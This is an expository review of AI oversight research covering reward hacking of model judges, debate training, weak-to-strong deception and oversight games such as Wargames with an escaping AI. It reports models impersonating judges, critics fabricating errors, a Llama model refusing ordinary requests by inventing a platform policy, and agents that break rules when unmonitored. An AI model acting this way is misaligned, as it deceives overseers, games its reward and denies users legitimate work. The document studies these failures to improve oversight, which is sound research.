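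In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained small agents in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards and made the agents more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. With five of the nine rewards, the true score fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of the five it fell suddenly.

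In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal was short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, so that the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car made no progress. In the Atari game, by contrast, larger agents did better on both the flawed reward and the true score.

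Those rewards were fixed formulas. Later work with model judges has produced mixed results. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. A fixed judge with 4 billion parameters picked the better of two drafts, and a separate 32-billion-parameter model provided reference scores. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger writers reached higher reference scores. When the judge reasoned first, the largest writer again had the highest peak, but its score began to fall after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter writer peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of the 460 steps.

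A stronger model may therefore gain more from a weak judge at first but start to exploit it sooner. However, the reference scorer was also a model, trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories. In one run, 94% of the stories from the best-scoring point in training opened with the same line, which few human readers would have wanted.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tried to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap between judge and model. Within one family of judges, models learned to exploit the weaker ones faster. Comparisons between larger and smaller trained models gave mixed results, so a weak judge is so far a more consistent warning sign of exploitation than a strong model.

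### Mathematics with and without a critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most direct test of debate under sustained training. They trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They never updated the judge, and the trained model soon overtook it.

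The baseline was ordinary RLAIF, with the judge's votes as the reward. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked early and then fell. The judge also got worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

During training, the model began to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60% mark. The model also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and sometimes declared that the problem itself was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

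Exploitation may take over because a trick that fools the judge on one problem will probably fool it on others, whereas a mathematical method helps only with certain problems. The researchers found support for this when they trained on a fifth of the data. When they rewarded correct answers, the model did much worse on new problems than on the training problems, but the gap was much smaller when the judge's votes were the reward.

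In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge voted. If the proposer received a reward of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*. With six favourable votes out of eight, for example, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The proposer and critic could both reason privately before writing. Kenton and colleagues intend to deploy only the proposer after training, so the critic matters only for its effect on the proposer's solutions.

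| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The researchers calculated how much of the gap debate had closed:

share recovered = (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

Because the baseline is a model that had already trained against the judge, this figure is not comparable to an ordinary PGR.

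The two-point gain is small and matters less than what happened after accuracy peaked. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. On a task with no answer key, developers could not tell when to stop the baseline run, because its reward would keep rising while its answers got worse.

The comparison has some weaknesses. It pools three baseline runs and four debate runs, but includes only one run with correct answers. The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower and spent half of each batch on the critic. Slower training may therefore explain part of the delay in exploitation, though probably not the higher peak.

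Two other remedies did worse than the baseline. When the judge had to choose between two solutions, the model exploited it faster. Making the model write in short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper. In early tests, critics that did not train alongside the proposer brought no improvement.

### Keeping the critic in check

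The critic could exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer arguments. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Penalties for exceeding 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but accuracy stayed stable.

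Kenton and colleagues now expect debate training to teach players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. A word limit is a crude restraint, since a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

Even with the limit, training did not make the critic honest. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But every concession reduced its reward, so by the end it rarely conceded. It often pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, and sometimes quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

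The researchers then weakened the judge so that it could hardly solve any problems unaided. Without a critic, the proposer exploited this judge faster than the normal one. A critique slowed this exploitation, and letting the proposer reply slowed it further. With both, training against the weakened judge produced a proposer nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and a single critique. The reply brought no benefit with the normal judge, whose verdicts were already reliable.

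This is encouraging evidence that debate can make up for a weaker overseer, but the arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. The proposer replied with capital letters and accusations. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading the reply than after the critique alone.

In another test, the proposer had instructions to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower than usual, and it sometimes revealed the instructions with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training soon overrode the instructions, and accuracy peaked at about the usual level, presumably because correct solutions won more votes.

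With the weakened judge, the researchers also prompted the critic to mislead. It kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same. This was a mild test of misalignment because reward can easily override a prompt, but may not so easily override a tendency the model has already learned.

The last experiment tested how well a critic could pass on information to the judge. The researchers stopped training the proposer and rewarded the critic using the correct answers. The critic learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well when its reward depended on its own verdict, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change. Either way, the critic could not easily use what it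 had learned to improve the judge's verdicts, which counts against the idea that stronger models naturally argue in ways a weak judge can check.

### How a model can improve while its judge gets worse

In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and others trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on an easier set of mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In a longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising.

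This can happen because the training compares several attempts at the same problem. An attempt becomes more likely if it earns more than the others, however low all the rewards are. Let *a* be the chance that the judge accepts a correct solution and *b* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. On average, training favours correct solutions as long as *a* is greater than *b*. If *p* is the share of solutions that are correct, then

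judge accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

Here are three invented situations:

| Situation | *p* | *a* | *b* | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 90% | 50% | 74% |
| Harsh critic | 80% | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Proposer has learned to persuade | 60% | 98% | 95% | 61% |

With the harsh critic, the judge is no more accurate than a coin toss. But a correct solution is still four times as likely to win as a wrong one, so training rewards the proposer for solving the problem. The persuaded judge is more accurate overall, but it is only three percentage points more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one. A persuasive trick that raises the chance of acceptance by more than three points therefore earns the proposer more reward than solving the problem does.

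The direction of the judge's errors therefore matters. A harsh critic makes the judge reject both right and wrong solutions, but can leave a large difference in how the judge rates them. That difference shrinks when a proposer trains against the judge alone, which makes the judge accept both.

Because these are averages, a judge can still be exploitable when *a* is well above *b*. If one type of wrong solution wins more often than correct ones do, training will favour that type. A very harsh judge also slows learning, because it rejects nearly every attempt and gives the model little to compare.

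Wells and others reported one random seed for each version. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the model had almost mastered its problem set before training, which they think is why its reasoning had to be limited to 768 tokens. In their own run with a misleading critic, the judge's verdicts on harder problems similarly got worse without lowering the proposer's peak accuracy.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test does not reliably predict how well it trains a writer either. In the story-writing experiment of Raychev and colleagues, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the reference scorer on human stories more often than judges that gave only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges produced the higher-scoring writer in seven of eight comparisons. One reasoning judge was also a better trainer when it agreed with the reference scorer 79.2% of the time than later, when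 it agreed 82.3% of the time. During training, the judge has to rank stories that the writer has adapted to what the judge rewards, and a test on human stories does not measure how well it does this.

### Whether the critic needs training

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N to test debate training with fewer resources. The test covered 28 difficult problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and the weaker Qwen3.6-35B scored every solution-critique pair.

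With all the scores in hand, the researchers could calculate the effect of more selection without generating anything new. If they rank the solutions from 1 for the worst score to 50 for the best, and best-of-N draws at random from this pool with repeats allowed, then

chance of choosing the solution ranked *r* = (*r*/50)^N − ((*r* − 1)/50)^N

The top solution has an 18% chance with N = 10 and a 33% chance with N = 20. The researchers could also apply selection to the critic. They first gave more weight to the critiques that lowered a solution's score most, then favoured the solutions that still scored well.

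Selecting solutions using the judge alone lowered accuracy on programming problems, even as the judge approved more of the solutions. On the visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Whether a weak judge's approval is a good guide to accuracy can therefore depend on the task.

Adding a critic reversed the harm on programming and also helped with formal proofs. Choosing the most damaging critiques brought no clear further gain. Letting the proposer reply helped on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs.

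Longer debates might help simply because the models write more. To test this, the researchers gave a proposer without a critic a larger thinking budget. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but extra thinking was more useful for proofs.

An ordinary prompted critic was therefore good enough here, whereas Kenton and colleagues found that the critic had to be trained alongside the proposer. The difference in optimisation may explain this. Best-of-N only chooses among solutions the model already writes, so a proposer cannot learn a trick on one problem and reuse it on the next. A fixed critic might be good enough for that much selection but fail once a proposer has learned to exploit its weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may matter only at that point, though its estimates were also too noisy to rule out a small benefit.

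### Wrong answers that fool other judges

A second judge could catch answers that exploit the first if the two had different weaknesses. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that many wrong answers fool several judges at once. In the experiment, Qwen3-4B answered grade-school math problems and judged its own answers without an answer key. Training then made the answers it had accepted more likely than those it had rejected.

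After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The pass rate depends on both right and wrong answers:

pass rate = accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted

Before training, 20.9% of the answers were correct. The judge accepted 96.4% of these and 65.1% of the wrong answers, for an overall pass rate of about 72%. Because most answers were wrong, the pass rate could rise a long way without any improvement in mathematics. In one run, the judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's pass rate did not become inflated.

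Other judges, which had played no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all agreeing | 44% → 55% |

With such a panel as the reward, the model learned to satisfy all three judges, and the share of its wrong answers that they unanimously accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

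Accuracy was low partly because Zhou's answer format discouraged the model from reasoning. The pass rate cannot exceed accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers, so a more accurate model can gain less by exploiting its judge. With reasoning allowed, Qwen3-4B was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only about nine points. Favourable results on tasks that a model has nearly mastered could therefore hide a problem that appears on harder ones.

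Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a more striking case in general chat. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, to train smaller judges and to score the models trained with those judges. When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning, the trained models eventually earned nearly perfect scores from them but lower scores from gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it.

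Models trained against judges that had learned to reason from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning also received higher scores from gpt-oss-120b itself. When the researchers read the replies, they found that the higher scores did not reflect better answers. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse requests, invent a policy that forbade them and add a note praising its own refusal. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy did not allow it to write essays.

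Changing gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target this trick did not stop it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed the Llama model above Gemini 2.5.

The Llama model was much weaker than the judges it fooled, so with enough optimisation a model can learn to exploit the mistakes of a more capable judge. People were vulnerable too in the experiments that trained models on human approval. The Llama result also weakens the evidence from any experiment that uses a stronger model's score as a substitute for the truth, since the same trick may have raised that score.

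### When the judge answers first

Zhou found that most of the exploitation stopped when the judge had to write down its own answer before making any comparison. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was told to work through the problem while it could see the proposed answer.

A judge that works independently and requires an exact match accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. Therefore

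share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

This judge solved 93% of the problems, so an independent check should have let through at most 7% of the wrong answers. It let through 71.9%, which means that seeing an answer was swaying its calculations. Zhou also trained the model with a judge that saw the proposed answer only after solving the problem. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, though the model's accuracy did not improve.

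The method depends on the judge being able to do the task. On programming problems, it reduced exploitation of a judge with 8 billion parameters but worsened it for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same limit with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs in batches of eight, and the two best-scoring programs became the starting point for the next batch. The score combined a set of visible tests with a verdict from Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted how many of the 96 programs in each run scored highly but failed hidden tests:

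| Task | Ordinary judging, two runs | Judge answers first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the interval task, a faulty program merged intervals that did not touch. Under ordinary judging, Opus identified the line that caused this and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. When Opus wrote its own solution first, that solution was correct and the problem disappeared. On the duration task, Opus's own solution was wrong, and in one run the programs ended up with exactly the same score on the hidden tests as that solution.

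A more capable judge was not always safer. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was the ordinary judge on the interval task, only 4 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests. When the judges were asked to solve the task themselves, Haiku succeeded in all three attempts and Opus in one. Developers can easily test whether a judge can solve a task before they rely on it.

Answering first therefore protects a judge only on problems it can solve. On problems that only the supervised model can solve, the judge still needs a critic or other outside help.

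## Experiments in which the supervised model works against its overseer

In reinforcement learning, models learned to exploit their judges because they were rewarded for the judges' approval. Two groups of researchers gave the supervised model a goal that conflicted with its overseer's from the start, then measured how oversight changed as the capability gap widened. Engels and colleagues used prompts to set models against each other in games. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) added a second, conflicting objective to weak-to-strong training.

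### Four games

Engels and colleagues ran most of their games between February and April 2025. The 14 models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B to the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT then used. In every game, one model played the overseer, another played its opponent, and one side had to win.

Mafia is a party game with six players, one of whom is secretly the Mafia. The other five are villagers, who act as the overseers and try to work out who the Mafia is. Each night the Mafia removes one villager, and each day the remaining players talk and then vote someone out. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia before it has removed too many of them.

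In the debates, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are its opponents. They argue for three rounds about questions from four datasets, 20 from each, and win if the judge picks the wrong answer.

In Backdoor Code, the opponent alters a working program so that it still passes its tests but fails on one particular input. The overseer reads the program and decides, by majority vote over five attempts, whether someone has tampered with it. The programs came from 225 competition problems.

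Engels and colleagues designed the fourth game, Wargames, themselves. One model plays an AI trying to escape from the company that built it, and another plays the company's monitoring system. Each submits five actions per simulated month. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates what happens and decides which side wins.

### From general ability to game ratings

The researchers gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, choosing the ratings that best matched the win rates across all pairings. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' replies. The weakest and strongest models were 274 points apart, so people would prefer the weaker one's reply about 17% of the time. With a 400-point gap, they would prefer it 9% of the time.

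The researchers expected a model's rating in a game to depend on its general ability *g* in three stages:

game rating = low plateau, if *g* is below *g*₁

game rating = low plateau + slope × (*g* − *g*₁), if *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂

game rating = high plateau, if *g* is above *g*₂

Below *g*₁ a model can't play properly, and above *g*₂ it has no room to improve. The first test used a simple counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and all three stages appeared. Weak models' programs often broke the rules, while the strongest models' programs played perfectly.

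For the oversight games, the researchers compared a straight line with versions that had a plateau at the bottom, the top or both. They chose among them using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalises each extra parameter.

| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises | Upper limit on one overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
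|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the opponent's | Rises | Between 9.4% and 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises faster than the opponent's | Rises | 9.4% |

The last column gives the highest success rate the researchers calculated for any chain of 1 to 20 overseers, so the rate for a single overseer is no higher.

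### Why a wider gap lowers success

Suppose the overseer stays the same and its opponent grows stronger. On the sloping part of the curves,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(L − n × gap) / 400))

where L is the overseer's lead in game rating over an opponent of its own general ability, and *n* is the slope of the opponent's line. In an invented game with L at 200 and *n* at 1, the overseer wins 76% of the time with no gap, 50% at a gap of 200 and 24% at a gap of 400. If *n* is zero, it wins 76% of the time at every gap.

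Mafia and Wargames can have encouraging slopes and still go badly for the overseer. Villagers gain more from general ability than the Mafia does, so their odds improve if both sides get stronger together. But if only the Mafia gets stronger, the villagers' odds get worse because they face a better liar.

In the debates, the opponent's slope was close to zero, perhaps because the same model argued both sides. Each pairing matched one judge model with one debater model, so any extra skill went both to the copy trying to mislead the judge and to the copy defending the right answer. The other games have no model that helps the overseer in this way.

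Khan and colleagues found a more favourable result, with extra skill helping the correct side more. In the experiment by Engels and colleagues, that effect would have made the debaters' rating as opponents fall as their general ability rose. Instead, the rating stayed flat on all four datasets, including the QuALITY stories that Khan and colleagues used, although Engels and colleagues describe their result as similar to Khan's. They used only 20 questions per dataset, so they could easily have missed a modest slope in either direction.

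Debate has the highest success rate of the four games, as Elasky and colleagues point out, largely because its rate levels off near 50%, whereas the estimates for the other games fall almost to zero by a gap of about 1,000 points. A judge that picked sides by tossing a coin would also be right half the time, and at a gap of 400 points the estimate for debate is less than two percentage points better than that.

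In Backdoor Code, models often failed to produce a working backdoor, and each failure counted as a win for the overseer. Stronger models produced more working backdoors, but overseers were about as likely to catch a working backdoor whichever model had written it. The steep slope therefore reflects better programming rather than better concealment. It could flatten once models reliably write working backdoors, since further programming skill would then add few wins.

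All the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, because no two models in the experiment were that far apart. They depend on the lines continuing to rise beyond the tested range, but the researchers' theory predicts that the lines eventually level off. If the opponent's rating levels off first, a fixed overseer's success stops falling.

### A student with a second objective

Yang and colleagues asked whether a student with another objective would sacrifice its performance on exactly the questions that it can answer but its supervisor cannot. The supervisor would then see good behaviour wherever it could check and miss the failures elsewhere.

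In their first experiment, the models compared two replies to a prompt and predicted which one people had judged less harmful. The supervisor learned from 4,000 correct labels and then labelled 4,000 new examples for the student. The models were four sizes of GPT-2 and two larger OPT models, all old even in 2024. The researchers trained each student in three ways:

- With no conflict, it learned only from the supervisor's labels.
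- With an explicit conflict, it also received a reward for favouring the harmful reply whenever it was already leaning that way.
- With an implicit conflict, it also learned from 4,000 correct labels about which replies were more helpful. Helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes pull in opposite directions, for example when a user asks for something dangerous.

To decide what a model knew, Yang and colleagues trained a copy of it on correct labels. The model counted as knowing an answer if this copy gave it a confidence of at least 75%. They then looked at the test questions that the student got right without a conflict and wrong with one, and calculated

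deception score = lost answers that the student knew and the supervisor did not / all lost answers

If a student loses 100 correct answers because of a conflict, and 35 of them are on questions that only the student could answer correctly, the score is 0.35.

The scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some passed 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. The score rose as the student became stronger and fell as the supervisor became stronger, with the other model held fixed in each case.

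The pattern held in a second set of experiments, where the researchers trained the models' own preferences between replies and the student was given only the supervisor's choice of reply, not its confidence. These experiments included the more capable Mistral 7B. The pattern also appeared in Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and a comparison between two generations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama suggested that ability mattered, not just size. The trend held at confidence thresholds from 70% to 85%. However, the researchers ran each experiment only once.

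### Whether the student was deceiving anyone

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the student chose which questions to fail. The stronger the student, the larger the share of test questions that only it can answer. Suppose that share is 30% for one student and 45% for a stronger one. If a conflict damages answers at random, the scores will be about 0.30 and 0.45, and the stronger student will seem more deceptive.

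Yang and colleagues checked for this with the largest GPT-2 as supervisor. With stronger students, the deception score grew faster than the share of such questions, particularly when there was an explicit conflict, and they concluded that stronger students were probably more prone to deceive. But they measured that share among all test questions. The share among questions answered correctly to begin with would be a better baseline, because only correct answers can be lost.

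The labels could also explain this pattern. In the first experiment, the student learned to match the supervisor's stated confidence. Suppose the supervisor gave the right reply a 95% chance on one question and a 55% chance on another. If a second objective lowers the student's confidence in the right reply by ten points on both, only the second answer becomes wrong. The student then makes errors where the supervisor was unsure, even if it has not learned to predict which questions the supervisor gets right.

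The researchers tried to prevent the problem by using only labels that were correct and confident, but the scores did not improve. They took this to suggest that students might infer the supervisor's weak areas in some subtler way, perhaps from which topics the labels covered. The result also fits the simpler explanation, because removing the uncertain labels leaves no labels on those questions to counteract the second objective.

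Yang and colleagues were more cautious about the students with no conflict. They compared these with students trained on correct labels and again found that errors were concentrated on questions whose answers only the student knew, especially when the gap between student and supervisor was wider. They acknowledged that they could not separate active deception from the effect of wrong labels, which do the most harm where the student would otherwise have been right. The same difficulty affects the experiments with a conflict, although comparing each student with its no-conflict version partly removes it.

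Whatever causes the losses, a supervisor that checks the student's work will underestimate them if half of the lost answers are on questions it cannot judge. Those are also the questions on which a student can outperform its supervisor, so a conflict can cancel the gain that makes weak-to-strong training worthwhile.

Placing an intermediate model between supervisor and student lowered the deception score and improved accuracy, much as bootstrapping had improved results in Burns and colleagues' chess experiments. The intermediate model could answer some questions that the original supervisor could not. But the improvement was limited, and the final student still lost some correct answers that the original supervisor could not have checked.

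### The effect of assigning the goal

Engels and colleagues gave the opponents their goals in prompts, which a model may not fully follow. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that the researchers left it out. When Kenton and colleagues prompted a model to give wrong answers, training soon overrode the instruction. An opponent's rating therefore depends on how fully it follows the prompt as well as on its skill. If stronger models had more training against deception, their ratings would rise too slowly with capability, and the games would make oversight across wide capability gaps look safer than it is. Engels and colleagues say that fine-tuning models to behave adversarially would be more realistic, but they could not train many of their models because they were proprietary.

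Other features of the games make the overseer's position look worse. The opponent only has to win, whereas a deployed model would usually have to do useful work as well. The overseer has to reach a verdict and can't ask for a second opinion or reject work that it doesn't understand.

The results also depend on design choices. Engels and colleagues warn that more Mafia players, or villagers of mixed ability, might change the slopes. In Wargames they limited the number of actions and told the narrator to be strict, hoping that the escaping AI's rating would then rise more clearly with general ability. This made little difference, but they kept the changes. The narrator is also a model with its own weaknesses, so a player might win by writing plans that appeal to it. Chatbot Arena measures what people like, so a model with a pleasant style can rank above one that reasons better, which shifts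 the first model's position along every curve.

The success rates are best read as estimates of what a model could do if it tried to defeat its overseer. They are weak evidence about a model with no such goal, because Engels and colleagues never had the same models play the same games cooperatively. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of the fall in success comes from opposition and how much from the greater difficulty of checking a stronger model's work.

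Yang and colleagues compared students with and without a second objective. Those without one had lower scores, but most of their scores were still well above zero and rose with the gap. A student's mistakes can therefore concentrate where its supervisor cannot detect them even when the student has no goal of its own.

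## The argument that exploitation has not yet had a chance to appear

When researchers gave the supervised model a goal that conflicted with its overseer's, a wider capability gap usually made oversight worse. The rising trends came from experiments without such a conflict and mostly without much training against the overseer. A sceptic can therefore accept every favourable result and still refuse to extend the curves to stronger systems. The argument has three premises:

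1. In the favourable experiments, little or nothing selected for exploiting the overseer.
2. Training will select for exploitation in stronger systems, or those systems will choose it themselves.
3. As the capability gap widens, the ability to exploit the overseer grows faster than the help the overseer gets.

If all three are true, the favourable trends depend on conditions that will not last, and no one should extrapolate them.

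Different researchers defend different parts of this argument. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue for a version of the second premise. Arcadia Alignment worries about the third, that models will become compelling faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to verify. Kenton and colleagues provide both evidence for the argument and the best objection to its third premise.

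### Three regimes

How dangerous an overseer's mistakes are depends on what the supervised model can gain from them. In weak-to-strong training, it usually gains nothing, because the supervisor writes its labels before the student starts. The student may copy the supervisor's mistakes, but it isn't rewarded for finding new ones, so training doesn't optimise it against the overseer.

Best-of-N and RLAIF do optimise against the overseer, even if the model doesn't intend it. Both favour outputs that the judge approves, including those it approves by mistake.

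A model could also know that someone is checking its work and plan around the checks. There is some evidence that models have the awareness this would require. *Why do models task game* investigates why models chase a task's score without doing the task properly. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did this depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success would earn points. A model would need this sensitivity to the overseer to plan around checks, but it falls well short of a long-term plan.

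The favourable experiments belong to the first regime or to the mild end of the second.

### How mild selection can mislead

An invented example shows why the amount of selection matters so much. Suppose a model's answers to a question fall into three groups:

- 50% are correct, and the judge scores them 0.9.
- 49% are wrong, and the judge scores them 0.3.
- 1% are wrong but convincing, and the judge scores them 1.0.

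Best-of-N picks a correct answer when the N draws include at least one correct answer and no convincing wrong ones:

accuracy = 0.99^N − 0.49^N

The first term is the chance that no draw is a convincing wrong answer, and the second is the chance that every draw is an ordinary wrong answer.

If a critic exposes nine in ten of the convincing wrong answers, the judge scores the exposed ones 0.3 as well. Only 0.1% of answers still fool the judge, and accuracy becomes 0.999^N − 0.499^N.

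| Answers drawn (N) | Average score, judge alone | Accuracy, judge alone | Accuracy with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.87 | 90% | 93% |
| 16 | 0.91 | 85% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0% | 37% |

A researcher who stopped at four draws would see accuracy rise from 50% to 90% and might expect it to keep rising. Accuracy peaks at six draws and then falls, while the judge's score keeps rising. The convincing wrong answers were present from the start, but without selection they lowered accuracy by only one point, which few experiments could detect.

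Accuracy is much higher with the critic at 16 or 100 draws. But the critic only delays the fall in accuracy, which is the same at 1,000 draws with the critic as at 100 without it. A critic that exposed more of the convincing wrong answers would delay the fall further.

Critics also raise false objections. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, they did so in 0.8–1.7% of cases on the visual puzzles and 3.0–10.7% on programming problems. This does little harm to best-of-N, which needs the judge to accept only one good answer. In the invented example, accuracy at 16 draws would still be about 98% if the critic also persuaded the judge to reject a tenth of the correct answers.

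Reinforcement learning is less forgiving because its effects compound. In a simple model of it, each round multiplies the odds of one answer against another by *e* raised to the difference in their scores. Convincing wrong answers start at odds of 1 to 50 against correct ones and score 0.1 higher, so they catch up after

ln(50) / 0.1 ≈ 39 rounds

With the critic, they start at 1 to 500 and catch up after about 62 rounds. The critic that withstood ten times as much best-of-N selection withstands only about 60% more training, unless it also learns to expose the remaining mistakes. This is one reason to train a critic alongside the proposer.

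The example assumes that the judge scores its most convincing wrong answers above correct ones. If those wrong answers scored 0.8, no amount of selection would favour them over correct answers. A sceptic therefore has to show that a judge gives its highest scores to wrong answers, not just that it makes mistakes.

### How much selection the favourable experiments had

The best objection to the first premise is that some favourable experiments did select for persuasion. Khan and colleagues used best-of-16 sampling, scored by a copy of the judge. Arnesen and colleagues went further and trained their debaters on the judge's verdicts. Judge accuracy still rose in both experiments. Even best-of-16 selection can reveal a judge's weaknesses if they are common, since Arcadia Alignment found that keeping the best of ten was enough to bring out exploitation on some programming problems.

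A sceptic can reply that sixteen draws reveal only common weaknesses. If a trick appears in one answer in a thousand, the chance of seeing it in sixteen draws is 1.6%. In a training run that produces 100,000 answers, it will appear about a hundred times, and the model can then learn to use it.

The selection was also less direct than it could have been. Khan and colleagues' scorer was given only a placeholder for the opponent's reply. In Google DeepMind's 2024 experiments, as Arcadia Alignment points out, a model picked the argument it rated most persuasive. Selecting for general persuasiveness is less likely to favor arguments that exploit a particular judge's blind spots than selecting for that judge's score.

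The premise is weaker for the debate training of Kenton and colleagues. Their baseline run exploited the judge, so there was enough training for exploitation to appear. A lack of optimisation therefore cannot explain why accuracy held steady once they added a critic with a word limit. But the experiment covers one proposer, one main judge and one kind of problem, so it does not establish that the benefit grows with the gap.

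The first premise is plainly true of weak-to-strong training, but it may not matter. If developers only ever fine-tune a student once on fixed labels, future training will resemble the experiments in this respect. The premise matters once they use the student to reward another model, which is what the reward models in Burns and colleagues' preference task were meant to do. Results on that task were already poor, and optimising for such a reward model's score would favour whatever mistakes it had learned from its supervisor.

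### Why training might favour exploitation

Baum and colleagues defend a version of the second premise that does not require a model to have hidden goals. They start from the fact that breaking a rule is penalized only if someone notices. Drivers, for example, slow down for a speed camera and speed up after it.

Their main example is an agent that negotiates by email and must not reveal its employer's private messages. The negotiation has stalled, and revealing one of the messages would close the deal. They compare an agent that always obeys the rule with one that obeys only when it would be caught:

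| Situation | Agent that always obeys | Agent that obeys when it would be caught | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer would notice a violation | Reveals nothing | Reveals nothing | None |
| The developer scores the task but misses the violation | Reveals nothing, and the deal stays stalled | Reveals the message and closes the deal | Favours the second agent |
| No one scores the task | Reveals nothing | Reveals the message if it pays | None |

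Training never favours the agent that always obeys, and it sometimes favours the second agent. Baum and colleagues claim only that the reward favours the second agent, and more strongly when the reward for finishing the task is larger. They do not claim that every trained model will behave like that agent.

The size and likelihood of the penalty matter too. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, studies agents that earn a reward for completing a mission and lose some of it when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. In simple terms,

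expected reward for violating = reward for success − chance of detection × penalty

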